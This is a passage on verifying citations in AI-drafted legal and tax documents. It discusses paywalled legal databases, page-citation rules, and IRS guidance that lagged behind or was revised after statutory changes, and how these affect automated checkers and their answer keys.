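Some of the data that would close these gaps exists but costs money. Liu and colleagues needed Westlaw as well as the free CourtListener database to establish which citations in their experiments were genuine. One lawyer's filing cited "*Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975", but Westlaw assigned that number to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A checker without a subscription may be unable to discover this. The major citators are also commercial, so a developer without a licence will struggle to build the check that would catch *Quill*.

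Liu and colleagues argue that restricted access disadvantages both AI checkers and people without subscriptions. People without lawyers, who have the most to gain from a tool that drafts legal documents, also have the fewest ways to check its output.

In a 2024 case, *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard citations to case law that did not identify the exact page. Someone with a free copy of an opinion that lacks official page numbers can learn what the court decided, but can't cite it the way that judge required. Courts could solve this for new decisions by publishing opinions with permanent paragraph numbers, as British courts do. Adding the numbers requires no legal judgment.

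Official sources can also lag behind the law. *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* gives the law as of October 9, 2025, three months after the Act changed the standard deduction. During those months, the 2024 document still contained the $15,000 figure, which the statute had already overridden. The IRS (2024) announcement of that figure is still online, under a notice that it may not reflect current law. Readers will see the notice, but it is missing from the input when an entailment classifier receives only the paragraph about the deduction.

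Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Revisions to Revenue Procedure 2025-32* (2025) reports that the IRS then revised the correction itself on October 17, changing some of the numbers, adding a section, and posting the new version under the same name. A checker that had saved its copy a week earlier would have the right title and document number but outdated text. The remedy is to store each copy with its date, compare the copy regularly with the official page, and give no reward or penalty for a changed passage until someone has updated the answer key.
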